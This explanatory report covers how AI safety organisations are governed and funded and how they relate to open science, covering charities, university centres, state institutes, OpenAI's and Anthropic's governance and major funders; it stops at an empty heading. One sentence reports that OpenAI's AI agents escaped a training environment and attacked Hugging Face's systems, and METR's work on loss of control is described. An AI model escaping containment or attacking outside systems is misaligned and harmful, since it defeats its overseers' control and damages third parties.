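# How AI safety research organisations are governed and funded, and how they relate to open science

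## What are AI safety research organisations, and what does open science ask of researchers?

An AI safety research organisation is one whose stated main purpose is to study or reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The harm might come from people who misuse a model, for instance to write malicious software, or from AI systems that escape their developers' control. Some of these organisations run experiments on current models, others work on mathematics or philosophy, and many write and promote policy. Several hold that some AI research is too dangerous to share or even to carry out. This view is in tension with open science, the practice of sharing results and materials so that anyone competent can check and use them.

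The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. Even twice that total would be fewer people than many single universities employ. The estimate is rough, because the survey used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Its technical list also includes Apart Research twice. An academic commenter objected that the count leaves out university researchers who do the same work without calling it AI safety. Another commenter, from a Cambridge centre credited with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged in the total. *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, from an attempt to map the whole field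 in spring 2026, adds that some people hold posts at several organisations at once, which makes counting harder.

### Five kinds of organisation

The field's own directory, *Map of AI Safety v2*, sorts its entries into 16 categories, mostly by activity, such as forecasting, advocacy and empirical research. Sorting organisations by their legal home is more useful for questions about power, money and secrecy, because the legal home determines who employs the researchers, who holds their funds and whose rules they work under. There are five main kinds.

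Researchers at a university centre work under the university's rules on hiring and grants. One such centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked since 2016 on what it calls "provably beneficial systems", meaning AI whose good behaviour would rest on proof as well as testing. CHAI invited about 250 people to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

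An independent charity, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), hires its own staff and receives donations in its own name. METR studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.

A hosted project can look like an independent charity, with its own name, website and director, but legally it is part of another charity. American non-profits call this arrangement fiscal sponsorship. CARMA, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is a project of the charity Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs. According to Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, the host receives and holds the project's money, provides its contracts, files its returns and makes sure that the spending serves a charitable purpose. The Future of Life Institute,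 a charity that campaigns and makes grants, supported CARMA in 2025, and its *2025 Grants* notes that CARMA has a fiscal sponsor. Hosts charge for the service. At Rethink Priorities, a research charity, fees for new projects typically start at 14%, according to its *Special Projects*. A project's legal home can change as it grows, and both the forecasting group Epoch and the evaluator Apollo Research were once projects at Rethink Priorities but have since left.

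A state institute belongs to a government. The largest in the 2025 survey is Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, with an estimated 75 people across technical and policy work. It tests models and funds research elsewhere. METR, for example, lists it as both a partner and a funder.

The last kind is the company team, a group of safety researchers inside a firm that builds AI. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put Google DeepMind's team at about 30 technical staff, Anthropic's at 40 and OpenAI's at 15. The definition fits the team but not its employer, whose main business is developing and selling models. This makes company teams the hardest kind to count, and one commenter on the survey complained that its policy list included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic.

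### How the field began

The oldest of these organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. According to MIRI's own timeline, within three years of the founding Yudkowsky had come to see a problem in getting such a system to act on human values, which researchers now call alignment, and the institute turned most of its research to it.

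The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford followed in 2005, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its first funding was a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to the university from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that this part paid for a few people for three years. Much of the field's vocabulary came from Bostrom and his colleagues there. The institute closed in 2024 after a long dispute with its parent faculty.

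The central term is existential risk, which Bostrom used in the title of a 2002 paper. It means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as survival under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can remove. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* uses a narrower definition, a risk that threatens the existence of the species. In a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", Bostrom argued that such risks are special because the future could hold so much happiness that even a delay in reaching it is an enormous loss. By that reasoning extinction is a far greater loss, since it takes away everyone who would have lived later, and a small cut in its probability can outweigh large benefits to people alive today. Someone who gives no weight to possible future people has a less extreme reason to care, though still a strong one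 if the risk is real, because extinction also kills everyone now living.

Effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to wherever it estimates they do the most good, developed close by. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the Oxford institute, co-founded the movement and helped start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective. Many in the movement accepted the argument about future generations and concluded that donations to AI safety, which then had hardly any money, could do unusual good. They became some of the field's early funders. Ough reports that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, eventually became the Oxford institute's biggest donor.

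Cambridge got its counterpart in 2012, when the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with a donation from Tallinn. Its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. CSER studies biological and environmental dangers as well as AI, and is now one of three centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Future of Life Institute held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. According to its *Our history*, it brought AI developers and academics together in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and opened a grant programme for safety research that year. The circle of people involved was small. CSER helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting, and Tallinn also sits on the Future of Life Institute's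 board.

OpenAI came next. It was announced on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interest (Fortune, 2015). Unlike the earlier bodies, it intended to build advanced AI as well as being concerned about its risks, a difference that mattered later.

The number of organisations grew slowly until about 2020 and then quickly. Anthropic, another company that develops frontier models, was founded in 2021, and Epoch in 2022. METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in measuring what models can do and how they might go wrong, were founded in 2023. Britain and the United States set up state institutes the same year, and the European Union's AI Office opened in 2024. According to the survey's fitted curve, the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year from 2010 to 2025.

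### What open science asks

*The Normative Structure of Science*, by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942), is the classic account of what scientists owe one another. Merton wrote it during the Second World War, with Nazi attacks on "non-Aryan" physics in mind. Scientists had no written code, so he inferred their rules from what they praised and what made them indignant. He identified four norms, all of which serve the goal of extending reliable knowledge.

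Merton called one of these norms "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Scientists today mostly say "communality", as BITSS's *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos* points out. Discoveries belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps a claim only to recognition. Since recognition depends on publication, scientists have a selfish reason to share. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Colleagues could admire his talent and modesty and still think he had acted wrongly, even though he gained nothing by keeping quiet.

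Under the norm of universalism, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria set in advance, regardless of the claimant's nationality, religion or class. Merton also concluded from this norm that research careers should be open to anyone competent.

Merton attributed scientists' disinterestedness to scrutiny by expert colleagues. Because those colleagues can test their work, honesty is usually in scientists' interest. He saw no good evidence that scientists are less selfish than other people, and he thought this scrutiny controls them less when they deal mainly with lay people, who cannot tell a sound claim from a bad one. Much of the work of AI safety organisations is aimed at lay people. MIRI turned towards addressing the general public in 2023, and METR writes for governments and citizens as well as companies. This is not evidence that either misleads anyone, but it makes scrutiny by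 other experts more important than in a field whose members write only for each other.

The norm of organised scepticism requires researchers to suspend judgement until they have the evidence, including about beliefs that a church, a government or a business would prefer to leave unexamined.

Merton's essay is more useful as a standard for science than as a description of it. For example, he assumed, without giving figures, that fraud was almost absent from science.

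Researchers now put these norms into practice by sharing papers, data, code and, in AI, model weights. A paper sets out the claim and the method. Other researchers can use the data to redo the analysis and the code to rerun it exactly. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Suppose a team reports that a model deceives its users under pressure. A reader with only the paper can judge the reasoning, and a reader who also has the data and code can catch statistical mistakes. Repeating the experiment requires the model itself. If outsiders can reach it only through the developer's servers, the developer can change or withdraw it before they try.

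Sharing research lets other people check a result and build on it, and gives credit to whoever found it. A paper is enough for credit, but checking a result often requires the data, the code and access to the model. A researcher can therefore get full credit for a finding that nobody outside the original team can test.

### Three meanings of openness

People who argue about "openness" in AI may mean publishing findings, releasing models, or disclosing funding and interests. An organisation can do any of these without the others.

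METR publishes its measurements and has no frontier model to release. It also names many of its donors and says that it takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it does use AI companies' models for free. Safe Superintelligence, a company led by OpenAI's first research director, Ilya Sutskever, is far less open. It had raised about $3 billion by spring 2026, and *AI safety ecosystem research notes* could find no public output from it beyond a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. OpenAI's founding statement fell between the two. It "strongly encouraged" researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code and promised to share any patents with the world, but a laboratory could do all of this without releasing its model weights.

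Merton's norms give almost unqualified support to publishing findings. They apply less clearly to releasing weights, which are both an object of study and a working product. Merton saw that common ownership of knowledge clashed with private ownership of technology, and he described scientists, including Einstein, who took out patents to keep their work available to the public. OpenAI's promise about patents belongs to the same tradition. But the norm of common ownership concerned knowledge, and it does not settle whether the public should also get a machine that can be used immediately, for good or harm.

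Disclosure of funding falls under the norm of disinterestedness, but it is in some tension with universalism. If experts judge a claim purely on the evidence, it should not matter who funded it. Disclosure is most useful when readers cannot examine the evidence themselves and have to decide how far to trust the source.

### Two conflicts with open science

Merton made no exception for discoveries that are dangerous to share, although he observed in a footnote added after 1945 that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of what their work could do. Bostrom named this problem in a 2011 paper, *Information hazards*, which is on the Future of Humanity Institute's list of publications. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. For example, accurate instructions for making a virus more contagious are dangerous because they are correct, so the usual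 remedy for bad information, exposing the error, doesn't help.

One conflict therefore concerns what safety organisations withhold. In a strategy update, Nate Soares (2018) of MIRI announced that the institute would share less of its research by default. Withholding the work did good if it would have helped somebody build a dangerous system. Otherwise, other researchers lost the chance to correct or use it, and some may have spent years repeating it. Outsiders have trouble telling which is true without reading the work.

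The other conflict is over the restrictions these organisations want to place on everyone else. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on training runs larger than the one behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, and in 2025 its staff drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Unlike an organisation's own secrecy policy, rules like these would bind researchers who never accepted the reasoning behind them. How far they would limit science depends partly on how one views a large training run. It can be seen as manufacturing, which governments regulate all the time, but it is also an experiment, and often the only way to learn what a model of that size can do. Both conflicts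 arise when an organisation uses unpublished results to argue for restrictions, because the people the rules would bind cannot check the evidence for them.

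## Who governs these organisations, and to whom do they answer?

When outsiders cannot check a safety organisation's evidence, it helps to know whether anyone could correct the organisation if it went wrong. That depends largely on the kind of legal entity it is or belongs to. The table gives the usual arrangements in Britain and the United States.

| Kind | Who appoints and dismisses its leaders | Who can stop a project | What the law makes it disclose | Who outside can object |
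|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | The university, usually through a faculty | The faculty, which controls hiring, contracts and the use of grants | The university's accounts, and internal records on request if it is a public body | Funders, by withholding money; otherwise few |
| Independent charity | Its own board, whose members usually choose their successors | The board or the director | Yearly accounts and the names of board members, but usually not of donors | A charity regulator or, in the United States, a state attorney general |
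| Hosted project | The host charity's board, which may leave the choice to the project | The host's board | Little of its own, since its money appears in the host's accounts | The authority that supervises the host |
| State institute | A minister or cabinet secretary, directly or through officials | The same minister, or a legislature that cuts the budget | Records on request, except those that touch on security or trade secrets | Legislators, auditors and courts |
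| Company team | The company's executives, under its board | The executives or the board | Finances and risks to investors, if listed; in California, large developers' safety frameworks and serious incidents | Shareholders and regulators |

A donor can stop giving and a critic can publish a rebuttal, but neither can normally make an organisation replace its director or explain a decision. Compulsory disclosure is of limited help. Most American charities file a yearly tax return, and these returns can reveal useful information. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, a scholar of non-profits noticed in OpenAI's return for 2024 that its mission statement no longer included "safely". But the non-profit reported only $4,433 in contributions and $7.6 million in grants for the year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), although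 it controlled one of the world's most valuable start-ups. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned that such forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed even though it had plenty of money in its last years. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million, from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. By then the institute was outgrowing the faculty, which housed it, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. But it could not hire anyone without the faculty, which had little capacity to process appointments and in 2020 froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent.

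The faculty occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiation, but the institute shrank. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who had led a Covid-19 forecasting project there, wanted to expand it worldwide. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept. The institute then asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. By June 2022 the institute had no more people than in 2017.

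In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. During the investigation he could not contact his colleagues, and the university told staff who asked about the institute's future that this was a matter for the director. Senior staff considered hiring a chief executive, joining one of the colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford, but none of these happened. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned in March 2024 that the institute was closing when an IT worker asked for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

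Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. It said that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided on the closure after doing so, and it recognised the institute's "important contribution". Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute and had denied that the email played any part. The freeze came more than two years before the email surfaced, so the email cannot have started the trouble, though it may well have made the institute harder to save.

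The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Carrick Flynn, a former staff member, needed 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and concluded that Oxford had killed the institute. The final report, by the senior researcher Anders Sandberg, is more self-critical. In the part posted on the Effective Altruism Forum (Pablo, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*), Sandberg complained that the rules made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. But he also admitted that the institute had invested too little in university politics, had made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and had "somewhat failed" to replace its informal structure as it grew. In separate reflections, he added that its members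 had perhaps come to share a picture of the future that needed more constant challenge.

Critics put more of the blame on Bostrom. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years while working at the institute, thought Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the biggest single cause. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who designed the institute's programme for young researchers, complained in his August 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The university's grievances were mostly petty, such as staff travelling without risk assessments.

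Both sides probably contributed. The Global Priorities Institute, a centre in the same faculty that also studied large questions and had ties to effective altruism, outlived Bostrom's institute, which suggests that the faculty could work with such a group. But it was also more conventional academically, so its survival is equally consistent with the faculty disliking unconventional research. Neither account indicates that Oxford wanted to suppress a particular conclusion. The case does show that donors can have little control over a university centre. Even the biggest funder of Bostrom's institute could not get its money spent, and nobody outside the university could make it give a fuller explanation.

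### Charities, hosts and people with two jobs

When a research organisation leaves a university, the faculty no longer controls it, but someone must still be legally responsible for it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, began inside Bostrom's institute and then left Oxford. While it was applying to become an independent charity, its fiscal sponsor was Effective Ventures, a charity that hosts effective altruist projects. GovAI said that its director, Ben Garfinkel, made most of the important decisions under the authority of Effective Ventures' trustees. An advisory board would take over from the trustees once GovAI was independent. Until then, the board could only make recommendations, which GovAI promised to follow.

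The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has a similar arrangement with Rethink Priorities. According to IAPS's *Governance*, Rethink Priorities' operations department handles the institute's administration, and the institute is accountable to Rethink Priorities' board. The institute takes no money from for-profit organisations, which protects it from pressure by such funders. But Rethink Priorities' board can still overrule it, so assessing the institute's independence also means examining Rethink Priorities.

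The Oxford case makes hosting look attractive, because a host whose business is supporting projects has less reason than a philosophy faculty to resent unusual ones. But if the host gets into legal or financial trouble, every project under it may suffer, including those that had no part in causing it.

Overlapping jobs can create conflicts of interest. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder and former director, chaired its advisory board while leading long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind, a company whose conduct the centre might study. Under GovAI's recusal rule, people with a moderate or strong conflict of interest were to stay out of the decision. Those with a strong conflict were also to refrain from giving opinions or any other input that could bias it.

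The extra step for strong conflicts is sensible, because someone who leaves the room for the vote may already have decided the outcome in earlier discussion. But the published rules do not define a strong conflict or name anyone to judge one, and they rely on people to recognise their own conflicts. They also work best for single decisions, such as whether to publish a report on DeepMind. A chair's influence on a centre's research priorities builds up over years, and leaving particular meetings does not prevent it. The centre could avoid this only by choosing a chair without such a job, but it would then lose someone who knows how a frontier AI company works. It did refuse donations from for-profit organisations, which at least ruled out donations from DeepMind.

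### State institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister answers for it in Parliament. It started in 2023 as a taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, gave it its present name and changed its focus, neither of which required a vote in Parliament. He announced that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

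Its American counterpart changed more. The Department of Commerce set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, following an executive order by President Biden, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre is still responsible for testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. It is now also responsible for assessing foreign AI systems and protecting American companies from burdensome rules abroad.

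Both institutes kept frontier models on their agendas, so the name changes were less drastic than they sounded. But a minister can end a line of research with an announcement, and the researchers have no independent board to protect it. Unlike the charities, though, state institutes are accountable to voters, who can eventually remove the people in charge.

Their freedom to publish has limits. In late 2024 the two institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results, but their access depended on voluntary agreements and they had to respect the companies' secrets. They can also withhold findings for reasons of national security. Politics may affect how a government presents the findings it publishes. In September 2025 the American centre released an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance and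 security, and Lutnick used the occasion to warn against relying on foreign AI. The tests may have been sound, but the department that released them also promotes American industry.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

A company's safety researchers work for its executives, who can reassign them or close their team. Over roughly two years OpenAI dissolved four teams concerned with safety, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company. The board is supposed to keep executives in check, and OpenAI's board was unusually free to do so. Until 2025 the directors of a non-profit controlled the business, and their duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion by 2024, had no seat on the board.

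On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts what followed. The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board, and he resigned the same day. By 18 November investors and employees were pressing for both men to return. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire them to run a new laboratory, and nearly 670 of about 700 employees, whom Microsoft had assured of jobs, signed a letter threatening to follow unless the board reinstated the pair and resigned. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again under a new board, on which only Adam D'Angelo remained from the old one. Altman had no seat at first but later regained one.

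Nobody disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss Altman, but it was of little use because the company's value lay mostly in its staff, who could leave for Microsoft. Microsoft was ready to take them and had enough money and computing power to do so, which gave it a decisive influence without a seat on the board.

However, the episode was a messy test of whether a board can stop something dangerous. The directors publicly complained about a lack of candour and did not point to a particular unsafe system. One source described the quarrel as a clash between commercial and non-profit cultures, while Fortune (2026) reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. The employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe, but they also stood to lose money if the company collapsed. The directors might have kept more employees on their side if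 they had had documented evidence of a serious danger and explained it to them immediately. This is a guess, and the events of November 2023 are only weak evidence for it.

Boards can also be too secure. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, whose independent directors could harm its owner, Unilever, and were hard to remove. A critic it quotes called this "an ill-considered arrangement". People who share the directors' aims will see such insulation as a safeguard, but it also protects directors who are mistaken, and the public has no vote on who the directors are.

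Fan and Nguyen recommend a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a committee might notice dangers earlier, but it would not have changed the outcome in 2023, because a majority of the whole board acted then and still lost.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 is the clearest case in the field of an outside authority altering who controls a laboratory. The company reorganised partly under pressure from investors, who had provided $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it adopted a more conventional structure, with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged that plan because the non-profit's assets were charitable, and after long negotiations they accepted a revised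 one that left the non-profit in charge. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) to have won concessions on the use of charitable assets and on the priority of safety.

The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares in a new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received slightly more, roughly 27%, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The foundation's shares and its rights to more were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider society's interests as well as shareholders', but they have wide discretion over how to weigh them.

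The foundation therefore controls the company through special rights, since its shares alone would not give it control. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The terms that the attorneys general accepted require the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. The non-profit also gave up some power. Its board used to decide alone when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That decision would have ended the partnership with Microsoft. Under the 2025 agreement, an independent panel has to verify that decision.

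The weak point is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. One year after the deal, *OpenAI Report Card* counted 11 foundation directors, nine of whom were on both boards. The other two were Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for a second such director. So if the foundation wanted to dismiss the company's directors, nine of the 11 people deciding would be voting on their own removal. Under the old structure, one board governed everything. Directors who know the business are harder to mislead, but the overlap makes the foundation unlikely to oppose the company. The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum required without achieving the purpose.

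Outside authorities continue to scrutinise OpenAI. In July 2026 news broke that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California attorney general's office is investigating. Litigation has also revealed facts missing from the charity's tax returns. Elon Musk, an early backer, sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its mission, and a court filing in the case showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI.

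### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation with shareholders from early on, and it added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to guard its mission. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, with no right to profits. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust was to elect one of the company's five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic described the five trustees as having no financial interest in the company and having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees choose their own successors.

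In early October 2026, four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board were for the trust's directors, but the trust did not have a majority because one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Loops (2026) worked this out from the company's certificate of incorporation. The agreement that governs the trust was not public, so outsiders could not tell who might dissolve the trust.

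Anthropic's stock exchange listing on 19 November 2026 required much fuller disclosure and brought a new division of voting power. Ordinary investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the founders would keep this power even after giving away nearly all their own shares. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, drawing on the final prospectus, explains that each founder, including Amodei, has one vote on how to use the Class F votes, which generally follow the split among Class A shareholders if the founders cannot reach a majority.

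The trust still elects and removes most of the board's directors, while the founders' share dominates elections for the rest. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it does not run the company or set its strategy. If the trustees lost confidence in him, they would have to find directors willing to dismiss him.

Even then, the trustees might not have the final say. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the registration documents that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees sided with them. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. At OpenAI in 2023, staff without a vote defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, but they could also join the founders in overruling the trust by legal means. This may be a sensible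 protection against trustees who lose their judgement, but it also makes the trust weakest when a check would matter most, in a dispute where the founders and most of the staff want to go ahead and the trustees do not. Anthropic has not yet had a public dispute of that kind.

In late October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank. The others were Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. All are independent and have reputations to protect, but none made a career in AI safety, and thezvi thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Their lack of experience in the field may be acceptable, since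 the trust's main task is to choose directors, if those directors have the expertise or can get it. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Because the trust controls most board seats, stock exchange rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The founders' special share lapses if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days and a further 450 days then pass. Other events can also end the arrangement, such as dissolving the company through which the founders hold the share. Public shareholders would then fill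 the seats that the trust does not, a few at a time, because directors would serve staggered three-year terms.

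## Who pays for AI safety research, and how are grants decided?

Safety organisations outside companies and governments live mostly on grants, and the largest share of that money comes from one married couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They give through Coefficient Giving, whose staff choose the grants. Manifund, a platform on which donors fund projects in public, keeps a running table of the field's funders. Its latest figures, for AI safety only, are these:

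| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Donors whom it advises | not given | $100M |
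| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| Four smaller funds | Various | $7M | $33M |
| Sum | | $566M | $1,852M |

Some dollars appear twice, because funders give to one another.

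The figures for 2025 rest on better evidence than the forecasts. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an August 2026 version of the table, gives sources for many of the numbers in its footnotes. The compiler got Coefficient's total by adding up the grants in its public database and could not count unpublished ones. Longview's $60 million came from a member of its staff. The forecast for Longview was much less reliable. The compiler doubled the growth in the total on Longview's website over the first half of 2026 to get $350 million, which the later table cuts to $200 million. The later table also raises the forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund from $30 million to $64 million.

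Alexander Berger reports in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Manifund found only 232 public grants for AI safety of every kind, so either nearly all of those were technical or many grants are missing from the database. Berger also warned in March that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026. In September, however, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient would give away about $2 billion that year across all its causes, half of which would go to AI safety if Manifund is right.

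Governments spend much of their AI safety money on staff at their own institutes, which tables of grants leave out. Britain's AI Security Institute also runs a grant programme, the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the programme had £27 million available and made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, and Microsoft and others also contributed. So a frontier AI company may partly fund a researcher who has a grant from the British state.

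Companies spend most of their safety money on their own teams. The 2025 survey of the field counted about 85 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Berger writes that such people can earn millions of dollars a year. At $1 million each, which is probably too low, their pay would total $85 million, more than any funder in the table except Coefficient gave in 2025. That excludes computing, which may cost more than the researchers. Companies also support outsiders, often in kind. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits on its own service to people studying the safety of open-weight models.

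### How Coefficient Giving decides

Coefficient first chooses which causes to fund. According to Forbes India, Tuna settled on three tests: how many people a problem affects, how many others are already working on it, and whether philanthropy could make real progress. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that passed. Each cause has its own budget, and Coefficient's leaders have traditionally tried to set the budgets so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in one cause as in another.

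Programme staff then find projects, mostly through their own research, though they also publish requests for proposals. In 2026 Coefficient also invited people to found new organisations. It offered them up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. A staff member investigates each candidate and decides whether it meets the standard for funding, and senior colleagues approve the grant. Low-risk grants go through a shorter investigation and approval process. A donor then pays, usually Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Formally, Coefficient only recommends grants, but almost all of Good Ventures' grants come from its recommendations.

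Coefficient has a much clearer standard for grants in global health than in AI safety. In global health, its staff convert benefits into years of healthy life, and each dollar has to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented, so the decision on a safety grant depends far more on what the programme officer thinks of the people and the idea.

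The officer's own interests therefore matter. Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading shares on a restricted list and from trading on confidential information. It lets them join grantees' boards under certain conditions but encourages them to be observers instead. Such rules can't remove every tie in a field this small. In his letter, Berger praises MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that Coefficient funds, and mentions in a footnote that his wife works there.

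### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

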